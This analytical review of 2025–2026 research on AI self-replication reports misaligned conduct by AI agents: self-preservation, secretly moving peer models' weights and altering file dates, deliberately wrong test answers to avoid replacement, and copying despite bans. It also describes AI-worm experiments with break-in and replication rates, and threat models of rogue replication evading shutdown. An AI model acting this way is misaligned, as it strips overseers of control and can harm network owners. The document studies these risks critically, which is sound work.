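In the second situation, an automatic process kept shrinking the service to free up resources. The agent's instructions were to treat keeping the service available as its primary mission and to respond if the number of copies fell. Adding copies to the same service did not help because the process kept removing them. To complete the task, the agent had to set up a new, separate service, which the researchers call an escape.

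| Model | Overuse, overloaded service | Overuse, shrinking service | Set up a new service as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents tend towards uncontrolled replication, but that is true only if making too many copies in a single trial counts as a tendency. Fourteen of the 21 versions did so at least once in the first situation, and 11 did in the second. Only seven and eight, respectively, did so in at least half of their trials. When the service was under threat, overuse rose sharply for the Claude models but disappeared for Qwen2.5-72B.

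The researchers also repeated the first situation with a ban on using the cluster's resources, and then with the ban plus a warning that a failing agent would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without the ban, two of ten with it, and three of ten with the ban and the warning. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but the rise from two to three is a single trial. Their table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban perfectly but that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials under each version of the ban, which contradicts their statement that the Claude models obeyed it perfectly.

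The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, reported the same line of experiments in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The July 2025 edition covers the overloaded service, and the February 2026 edition adds the shrinking one. Its figures for the shrinking service match Zhang and colleagues', so the two publications are not independent evidence. For the February edition, the laboratory tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for other risks, but the replication table includes only the older ones.

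Its case studies suggest that much of the overuse came from poor work. Qwen2.5-72B kept enlarging the service that the automatic process was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a good new service, then checked the original's size, as instructed, saw that it was still shrinking and set up another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large companies usually restrict what an agent can do on a cluster, but argue that individual developers and small teams often give agents direct control, as these tests did. In that setting, even an agent with no goal of self-preservation could run up a large bill.

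### Results on 2026 models

Newer studies examine self-preservation more broadly, and one includes the copying of weights. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. In one scenario, the agent had to move recently updated files off a server before the server closed, and the other model's weights were too old to qualify. In another, the agent had to delete files to free up space. Nobody asked the agent to save the weights in either scenario.

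Gemini 3 Pro moved another model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. In one trial, it changed the file's date so that the file would qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro also moved weights frequently when tested in harnesses that companies use for real work. These agents saved a file but did not install or start the other model.

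*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a partial replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. In tests where the agent graded a colleague's work, it protected human employees from dismissal about as much as it protected AI agents from shutdown. Loyalty to other AI systems therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, at least in the grading tests.

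*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent study, tested 15 models. A simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or whether to hand its work to a replacement. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

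The study counts arguing, stalling and leaving things out of a report as self-preservation, along with self-copying, so these figures are not replication rates. In 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, the agent handed the decision back to the person, which many users would consider reasonable. No comparable figure exists for how often 2026 models copy themselves unasked, and none of the agents in the 2026 break-ins is known to have done so.

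### Survival, a literal reading or a role

The best explanation for the cluster results is that the agents took their task literally. They had orders to keep a service available, and making copies was a way to do that. Instructions also mattered in a Google DeepMind study from March 2026. Kahn reports that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the researchers removed wording that stressed how important the goal was.

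This explanation fits the weight-saving results less well, because the prompts there did not stress a goal. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, because in 99% of the replication's Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misaligned behaviour, the model both acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

The best evidence that agents sometimes protect themselves comes from pairs of scenarios in *SurvAIval* that differ only in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would get them replaced and their weights deleted, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Other pairs suggest reasons for resisting other than self-protection. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents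 resisted a cost cut in 64% of runs when it would remove an ordinary tool, and in 51% when it would remove the agent itself.

A model may also be playing a part. Its training data probably includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a test about an AI facing deletion resembles those stories. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that two of the three models whose reasoning they could read called almost every run a test and still showed self-preservation. The researchers conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause. That conclusion is fair, but it does not rule out role-play, because a model can play a part while knowing it is being tested. An agent that copies itself while role-playing still creates an actual copy if its tools are real.

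Applying such paired scenarios to replication could help separate the three explanations. The researchers could rerun the shrinking-service test, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | If the agent is protecting itself | If it is reading the task literally | If it is playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable backup keeps the service available | It still copies itself | It stops copying | It may still copy itself |
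| The process shrinks an ordinary program instead of the agent | It has little reason to make copies | It copies the program | It makes fewer copies |
| Dry technical wording replaces talk of threats and deletion | It still copies itself | It still copies itself | It makes fewer copies |

The predictions are imperfect because an agent could have several motives, and dry wording might also make a real threat harder to notice. The test would need more trials than the cluster experiments had. Researchers would need about 50 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 24% versus 5%, which they would usually miss with only ten of each.

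## Spreading from one machine to the next

In the Fudan trials, the agent had a login for the machine it copied itself to. An agent that spreads through a network has to get into each new machine without being given a login, then install a working copy that can go on to the next one. Three groups of researchers tested whether agents could do this in 2026. In all three cases, people told the agent to spread and supplied the machines, so the results don't show whether an agent would try to spread without being told to.

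### Worms with and without a model

An ordinary worm breaks into computers using a fixed set of methods that its author chose before releasing it. In 2017, for example, WannaCry used a single flaw in Windows to spread, encrypting hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupting Britain's National Health Service. A patch had been available for months, and WannaCry could not use the flaw to break into patched computers.

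A worm that carries a language model can examine an unfamiliar machine, identify likely weaknesses, write an attack, and try something else if the attack fails. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes patching, the usual remedy, less effective, because fixing one flaw closes only one of the routes the worm might take.

The disadvantage of an AI worm is its size. WannaCry took up a few megabytes and ran on office computers, but the larger of the models that copied themselves in the trials by Air and colleagues takes up about 119 GB and needs two data-centre GPUs. An AI worm is also slow, because it may need hundreds of replies from its model for every machine it attacks.

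The three groups dealt with the size problem differently. Air and colleagues had the agent copy a whole model to every machine. Guan and colleagues designed a worm that installs the model only on machines with a GPU. On other machines it installs a small agent, which sends its queries to a machine that has the model. These small agents are not replicas in the strict sense, because they stop working if they lose contact with every copy of the model. Researchers at Anthropic tried splitting one model across several weak devices.

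A worm runs on machines it has broken into, so the budget for a rented copy, $66 a day for an H100, does not apply. The machine's owner bears that cost, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each further infection at zero. But the worm does need a supply of vulnerable machines with the right hardware.

Security researchers also use "AI worm" to mean a piece of text that spreads between AI email assistants by getting each one to pass it on. The text does not contain a model or take over the computers it passes through.

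### Palisade's hacked servers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published their results in May 2026. In each run, the agent started on one machine and had to break into another, which hosted a website with one planted weakness. The agent had the target's name but no information about the weakness. After breaking in, it had to copy a model and a harness to the target and start them. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

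| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
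| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4. Because people can remove refusals from an open model, 19% is the better guide to what Qwen3.5-122B could do for someone who wanted to release a worm. GPT-5.4's refusals are a more serious obstacle, because its users cannot retrain it. Qwen3.5-122B's refusal rate varied widely. It refused 62% of the time in these runs, never in 114 runs against another target, and 78% of the time in 421 further runs.

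Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, so Opus 4.6's 81% measures how well it installs another developer's model on a machine it has broken into.

The share of runs that produced a working replica rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, entirely because Opus 4.6 was better at moving and installing the model. Opus 4 gained administrator control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and produced a working replica in two. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time it tried, copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs, and produced six working replicas. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working replicas. The websites were so easy to break into that the test could not have detected an improvement in hacking.

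The open models found the break-in difficult. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of 48. The agent then had to hand over to a second agent, which did the copying. Qwen3.5-122B started the second agent in only half of the 30 runs where it had gained control, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27 of 28. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to file transfers that timed out or agents that filled their context windows, rather than to a lack of ability. They had not tuned the harness for this task, so a better one might well raise the success rates.

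There are too few runs to conclude that Qwen3.6-27B is a better replicator than the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B. The two models also ran in different harnesses, and the smaller one had a smaller file to move. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%, but GPT-5.4 was copying the larger Qwen model and did the whole job with a single agent.

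### Four machines in four countries

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights, harness and instruction there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each break-in exploited a different kind of weakness. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human intervention, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

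This is the clearest published case of a model spreading its own weights from copy to copy, but it is a single chain, and Air and colleagues give no success rate for it. They set up the machines so that each could find the next one under the same name, so the copies never had to search for a target.

The success rates for repeated copying come from a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B. Whenever a copy succeeded, the researchers saved the machine in that state and used it as the starting point for many attempts at the next step. The rates were 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If a chain had one try at each step, its chance of completing all three would be

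0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. A worm in the world would not be limited to one try, and each copy it made would get tries of its own. The falling rates do not show that copies get worse, either. The websites differed from step to step, and at the third step the copies gained control of the target in 96% of the runs they did not refuse. Most of those runs failed at the handover, because the second agent started in only 29 of 90.

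The targets had none of a company's usual protections, such as a website firewall, limits on repeated requests or software that looks for intruders. Each website also stored a login for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need more steps to get from the website to the machine running it. Air and colleagues acknowledge all this. They think, though they did not test it, that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that an open model can reach and break into.

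### A week on a network of 33 machines

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow published an experiment that covers some of what Palisade left out. Their worm started on one machine in an isolated network and had no information about the other machines, so it had to find its own targets. The network's 33 virtual machines imitated a company's Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one known flaw or configuration mistake of a kind that attackers use in practice. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

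The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Guan and colleagues have not named the model and have withheld much of the harness. They say they will let vetted researchers apply for access. Withholding these details makes misuse harder, but nobody outside the team can check the results until others get access.

| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the previous stage | Share of the network |
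|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | – | 95% |
| Administrator control gained | 23.1 | 74% | 70% |
| Copy of the agent running | 20.4 | 88% | 62% |

The paper wrongly states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found, whereas 23.1 divided by the network's 33 machines is 70%. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is correctly calculated as a share of the network.

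Copies made copies in turn, for an average of 5.1 generations per run. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh generation.

Single attacks often failed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates of the three stages to estimate how often one attack works from beginning to end:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

A worm that succeeds in 37% of its attempts can spread widely because it can try again. Two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time, and three about 75% of the time. In the experiment, new copies returned to machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because the remaining machines were harder to enter, and the spread slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets.

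In about two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the agent chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. The Palisade results for successive versions of Claude suggest that mistakes in carrying out a plan can disappear quickly, although those results are about installing rather than hacking.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could read public notices about these flaws, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). An ordinary worm could not have used them unless its author updated it. This result is the most direct evidence in any of the three experiments that an AI worm can do something an ordinary one cannot.

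### What the Toronto worm copied

The 20.4 copies contained the agent's software but not the model. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs, too few to equip the machines in 15 networks at once, so they kept the GPUs in a shared pool outside the networks. Every copy in the main runs relied on a model running in that pool for its reasoning. Five machines in each network represented GPU servers but had no GPUs.

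The researchers tested separately whether the worm could install its own model. They gave the agent an administrator login to a machine with a real GPU. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the agent set up a working model and launched a copy that used that model. On the same machines, it launched a copy without a local model in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%).

The paper therefore describes a worm that runs on stolen computing power by combining two experiments that were run separately. Guan and colleagues say that the shared pool did not inflate how far the worm spread, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one already running on an earlier machine. This is reasonable if the earlier machines stay online and can handle the extra work. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm that started with a single GPU.

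The researchers also wrote tools to help the agent copy itself, because it kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided. The model dealt with whatever the tools could not handle. The 88% in the table depends on these tools. Air and colleagues left more of the installation to the model and got much lower rates from the open models, although their agents had far larger files to install.

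Even with this help, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. WannaCry infected far more machines in less time because it did not have to work out how to attack each one. Guan and colleagues say the slow pace gives defenders longer to react, but they expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models become faster.

No machine in the network had antivirus software or any other tool to detect or block intruders, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case. They also chose not to give the worm any way to hide. An outside analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), calls the results stronger evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation, which seems right.

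The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, either after a failure or to get past a machine's security controls. The researchers had assumed they could not trust anything the worm controlled, so they put every containment measure outside the virtual machines. They also checked each infection by examining the machine directly instead of relying on the worm's records, which makes the infection counts more reliable.

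### Television boxes and other cheap hardware

Both of these worms need data-centre GPUs at some point. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could instead use cheap connected devices found in homes, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. These devices often have poor security, and no single company could switch them all off. Both researchers work at Anthropic, which published their results on 12 October.

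In one of several experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine kinds of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says the hardware ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small computer for hobbyists, to Apple computers and the RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for games. The result shows that a small model can install software on a variety of unfamiliar machines, which an ordinary worm can do only if its author has prepared for each kind.

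Another experiment dealt with memory. The researchers took a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and divided it among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 GB of memory. No box could hold the whole model, so each held some of its layers, did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. The model ran, at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an attack that took 300 replies of 200 tokens each (invented numbers, though Guan and colleagues also report hundreds of replies per target) would need

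300 × 200 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 154,000 seconds

or nearly two days, before counting the time the model needs to read anything. That fits with Zhou and Freeman's own estimate that such a worm would take days to double in number.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the remaining experiment, which tested whether a worm could spread across a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers put the worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

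Nobody has combined these experiments. The model that ran on television boxes did not spread, and the one that did is too large for those devices. 爱范儿 describes the research as a race between the largest model that fits on such devices (about 30 billion parameters, if several share it) and the smallest that can do the whole job. So far, the smallest capable model is still too large to fit.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

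Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if these models keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicating models "may be possible soon after". According to 爱范儿, they based the forecast on small models' gains of 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines results from many tests of general ability.

A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score on the index and still fail to spread, because much of what the index covers has no bearing on installing software on a television box. Only repeating the eight-machine trial with a newer small model would settle whether it can spread. Meeting the forecast would also show less than the headline suggests, because the targets in that trial were open to anyone. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed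 some security steps.

One of their results suggests that the forecast might be too cautious. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights had not changed, so the improvement came from the notes. A worm that passes notes to its copies could therefore do better than tests of a model without notes suggest, at least where it keeps reaching similar machines.

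Anthropic's results appear to conflict with Palisade's. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could not complete the whole chain, but Qwen3.6-27B had done so five months earlier in a third of its runs, and then three times in a row across four countries. The tasks explain much of the difference. Qwen had one named target at a time, on a server with a data-centre GPU, and a second agent to take over the installation. The models in Anthropic's trial had to find several machines and get a model running on hardware that resembled a phone or a television. Small models can already spread under favourable conditions, and the forecast is about less favourable ones.

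### The three experiments side by side

| | Air and colleagues, May | Guan and colleagues, June | Zhou and Freeman, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the targets | The researchers, who also named each one for the agent | The researchers, but the worm had to find them | The researchers, but the worm had to find them |
| Way in | One easy weakness per website | Known flaws, configuration mistakes and reused passwords | Open access, with no login needed |
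| Weights copied | Qwen's own, or Qwen's by Claude and GPT | None in the main runs; the worm's own model in a separate test | A working model had to run on each machine |
| Defences | None | None, and every machine could reach every other | Some security steps removed |
| What counted as success | The copy answers requests | An independent copy of the agent is running | A working model on all eight machines |
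| Main result | 33% for a model copying itself; 81% for Opus 4.6 copying Qwen | 20.4 of 33 machines in a week | All eight machines in four of five trials, by GLM-5.2 |

The Toronto experiment is the best evidence on finding and entering varied machines, and the Palisade experiment is the best on moving a whole model and having the copy carry on. Anthropic's experiment is mainly about hardware. The headline figures of 33% and 62% are not comparable, because the first is the share of attempts that succeeded against a single server, while the second is the share of a network that a growing number of copies reached in a week.

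### Old malware or something new

Several security specialists think the experiments received too much attention. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, as saying that the mechanism in Palisade's study is "very familiar to anyone who has studied malware in depth". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached".

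Both descriptions are accurate. Scanning a network, breaking in and copying files are old techniques, and the disagreement is about how much the planner adds. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which takes a lot of work, and releasing a worm that hits anyone with a particular flaw. With a worm that tailors its own attacks, they no longer have to choose, so a small company that was never worth a hacker's time becomes worth attacking, if only for its computers.

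The worm built by Guan and colleagues used only known flaws and configuration mistakes, so an organisation that had fixed all of them would have stopped it. They argue that most real attacks already rely on such weaknesses, because organisations are slow to fix them. WannaCry, for example, spread months after the patch came out. An organisation could have stopped WannaCry with that one patch, but to stop an AI worm it would have to be thorough in fixing known weaknesses across its systems.

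Another objection is that a worm's network traffic would reveal it. Watkins points out that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and *Live Science* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that businesses working on AI routinely move large models and start GPU servers, and that their agents transferred the files in several different ways. This reply is much stronger for an AI company than for a hospital, where a 119 GB transfer to an unusual destination should stand out. But a hospital has few suitable GPUs, so a worm built like the Toronto one would install mostly small agents there. Defenders would then look for a steady flow of questions and answers between infected machines.

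Watkins also thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 TB, which would require at least 63 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A worm is unlikely to find that many together on a poorly defended network. This is a good argument about the largest models, but it does not apply to Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one GPU.

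Anthropic's experiment drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan reports that Kurtzer thought the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and that its results still fell short of what the headline claimed.

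Kurtzer is right that no small model spread across household devices. His other points apply to nearly every capability test, including Palisade's and Toronto's, where researchers also launched the agents and told them to spread. Leaving out the login is more serious because it removes the break-in, the step where the Toronto worm failed most often. Zhou and Freeman called their tests simplified and said that small models cannot yet do the whole job. Their claim is about the future and depends on the forecast.

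The critics worry more about criminals than about an AI system that sets out to spread by itself. They differ mainly in emphasis from Air and colleagues, who discuss both possibilities and say that a rogue system faces extra barriers, such as getting hold of its own weights. A person with an open model does not face those barriers, and can also choose the harness, supply the first machine and pick a network that is likely to be vulnerable, which is roughly what the researchers did.

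David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the research there, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures soon. Some countermeasures already exist. Guan and colleagues say in answers published alongside their paper that even basic segmentation (dividing a network so that one infected machine can reach only a few others) would substantially limit their worm. They also list several traces the worm leaves that monitoring software could look for, but warn that an attacker could design a worm to leave fewer. Their experiment had neither segmentation nor monitoring, so it did not measure how much either would slow the worm.

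## Staying in operation, and being shut down

The last copy in Palisade's chain across four countries was still working when the researchers ended the experiment, less than three hours after it began. The Toronto worm ran for a week on machines that nobody was using or repairing. Outside a laboratory, even a working copy can stop running when a provider closes an account over an unpaid bill, a company changes its passwords, a disk fails, or an owner wipes a slow computer.

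Small daily risks add up. If a copy has a 5% chance of losing its machine on any given day (an invented figure), its chance of lasting 30 days is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

An AI system would be more likely to stay in operation if it looked after its copy, for instance by paying the bills and repairing faults, but this takes weeks of reliable work. It could also make new copies faster than old ones disappear, which requires a steady supply of new machines.

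### RepliBench's persistence tasks

AISI's definition of persistence includes staying out of human control for extended periods. One family of RepliBench tasks requires an agent to build, to a fixed specification, a system for controlling a network of machines. In early 2025, models struggled to set up robust, lasting agents from scratch. In the third quarter, AISI reported progress on several replication skills, though only in controlled, simplified environments, and persistence was still a weakness.

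In some RepliBench failures, models submitted incomplete work or ended their runs early, despite instructions not to. That tendency would matter more for persistence than for most tasks, because an agent that stops maintaining a server halfway through the month loses it.

Building a system to a specification is also easier than keeping it running for months while other people change passwords and close accounts. A 2026 model would probably score much higher on these tasks, since models have become far better at long software jobs. But a high score would be weak evidence that its copies could keep running. *SOCK* includes persistence in its definition of self-replication, though its tests are short too.

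METR's work on time horizons includes a more demanding example, which is setting up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures. In November 2025, METR listed this among jobs that it estimated would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. It expected OpenAI's models of the following six months to fail at such jobs more than half the time. METR based this forecast on the length of the jobs and had not tested models on this one.

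### The argument about rogue replication

In 2024, METR set out a threat model called "rogue replication". It defines this capability as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources an AI system needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. METR considers it one of two likely precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other is the ability to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. If models have neither capability, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low.

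*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that draws on METR's work, describes how one escaped system could become many by repeatedly earning money and copying itself, a loop that Qu and colleagues also propose. Grey and Segerie argue that once this works reliably, the developer can no longer stop the system by monitoring its own service or switching off its own servers. They fear a "point of no return", after which people could not regain control.

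They also argue that evolution could make the population better at surviving, even if nobody designed it to, because copies that earn more money or are harder to remove will outnumber the others. This requires copies to differ from one another and pass on their differences. Copies of the same weights are nearly identical, but their software and notes can differ. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, and Anthropic's small models did better when earlier copies had left them notes. However, the longest line of descent in the Toronto experiment was seven generations, which gives selection little time to have an effect.

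Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning, made in connection with Palisade's results, that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Palisade's experiment only partly supports this warning. It showed that copies could make further copies, but nobody tried to remove them, and the researchers could end the experiment at any time.

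### METR's verdicts on particular models

METR judged both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unlikely to lead to rogue replication through further development at the usual pace. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR deliberately used a high estimate of OpenAI's progress and projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. Grey and Segerie put the necessary time horizon at weeks.

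METR also argued that fraud-prevention teams and the police would be looking for a rogue system, so it would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably. METR had found that agents generally do worse in messy real situations than their scores on software tests suggest. Agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

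The six months covered by METR's forecast have passed, and the time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was already close to the high projection for OpenAI's models. The argument about opponents is less out of date, because no one tried to stop the agents in the published spreading experiments.

In early 2026 METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the rogue deployments that were possible as "minimal". METR expected robustness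 to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The companies could remove confidential details from the public report, and any of them could have left the exercise without explaining why. The finding also concerns machines that the companies own, where they can end a rogue deployment once they find it, so it is only indirect evidence about copies on other machines.

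### When a population grows

Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and *d* the share of copies that people remove or that fail per day. If both stay constant, a population that starts with *N*₀ copies has, after *t* days,

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

where e is about 2.718. The population grows only if *b* is greater than *d*. In other words, the average copy must make more than one other copy before it is lost.

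Nobody has measured *b* outside a laboratory. Zhou and Freeman say only that a worm on household devices might have a doubling time of "days". As an illustration, assume that the number of copies doubles every four days when nobody removes any. Then

*b* = ln 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.173

or about 17.3% a day. This is a continuous rate, and because new copies start copying at once, the population is about 18.9% larger after a full day. One copy would become 2^(30/4), or about 181, in 30 days. Removing more than 17.3% a day would make the population shrink. The table shows what different rates of removal would do to a population of 1,000.

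| Share removed per day | What happens | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Doubles every 4 days | About 181,000 |
| 10% | Doubles every 9.5 days | About 9,000 |
| 17.3% | Stays level | 1,000 |
| 25% | Halves every 9 days | About 100 |

At the break-even rate, the average copy lasts 5.8 days (1 ÷ 0.173). Defenders therefore have to keep finding copies within about six days on average, but they do not have to find every copy at once.

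Defenders have a much better chance of eliminating every copy while there are few. Suppose they remove 10% of copies a day, which is too little to stop the growth. A single copy might still be removed before it has made any others. If copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that one copy and all its descendants die out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate (*d*/*b*), or about 58%. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 0.4%.

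A team with a fixed capacity also falls behind as the population grows. If it can clean 50 machines a day, it can hold the number of copies level at 289 (50 ÷ 0.173), but a larger population would keep growing. If no copies were removed, the population would pass 289 after about 33 days. A measure that removes a constant share of the copies, such as an automatic check that a cloud provider applies to every account, does not have this problem.

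Real growth would slow down in any case, as it did in the Toronto experiment when the easy targets ran out. Money would also limit growth on rented machines. If each of the 181 copies needed its own H100, rent would total about $11,900 a day, rising to over $2 million a day after another 30 days of unchecked growth.

### Competitors, traces and a coordinated response

The argument that rogue replication could happen depends on copies earning money in competition with better-equipped companies. A company can run the same open model on cheaper hardware, serve thousands of customers at once and advertise openly. If it charges little more than its costs, a copy renting a single GPU would make hardly any profit to put toward renting another. This is a good reason to doubt that legal work could support a large population of copies. Crime may bring in more money, and running on stolen machines avoids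 rent, but both give victims a reason to look for the copies.

A copy running on a rented machine also leaves records with the provider. Copies made by the same system tend to behave alike, so once investigators understand one, they can search for others that run the same software or share a payment account. Copies would then be shut down in groups, and a population spread over 500 machines could depend on a handful of accounts. This kind of search would be much less effective on machines whose owners keep no records or never check them.

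Finally, governments, companies and security researchers would respond together to a spreading AI system. They have reasons to cooperate that they lack in an ordinary hacking case, because no country could count on controlling such a system. The history of worms offers some support. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. But that improvement took years, and luck has also helped. WannaCry's developers had accidentally included a kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours.

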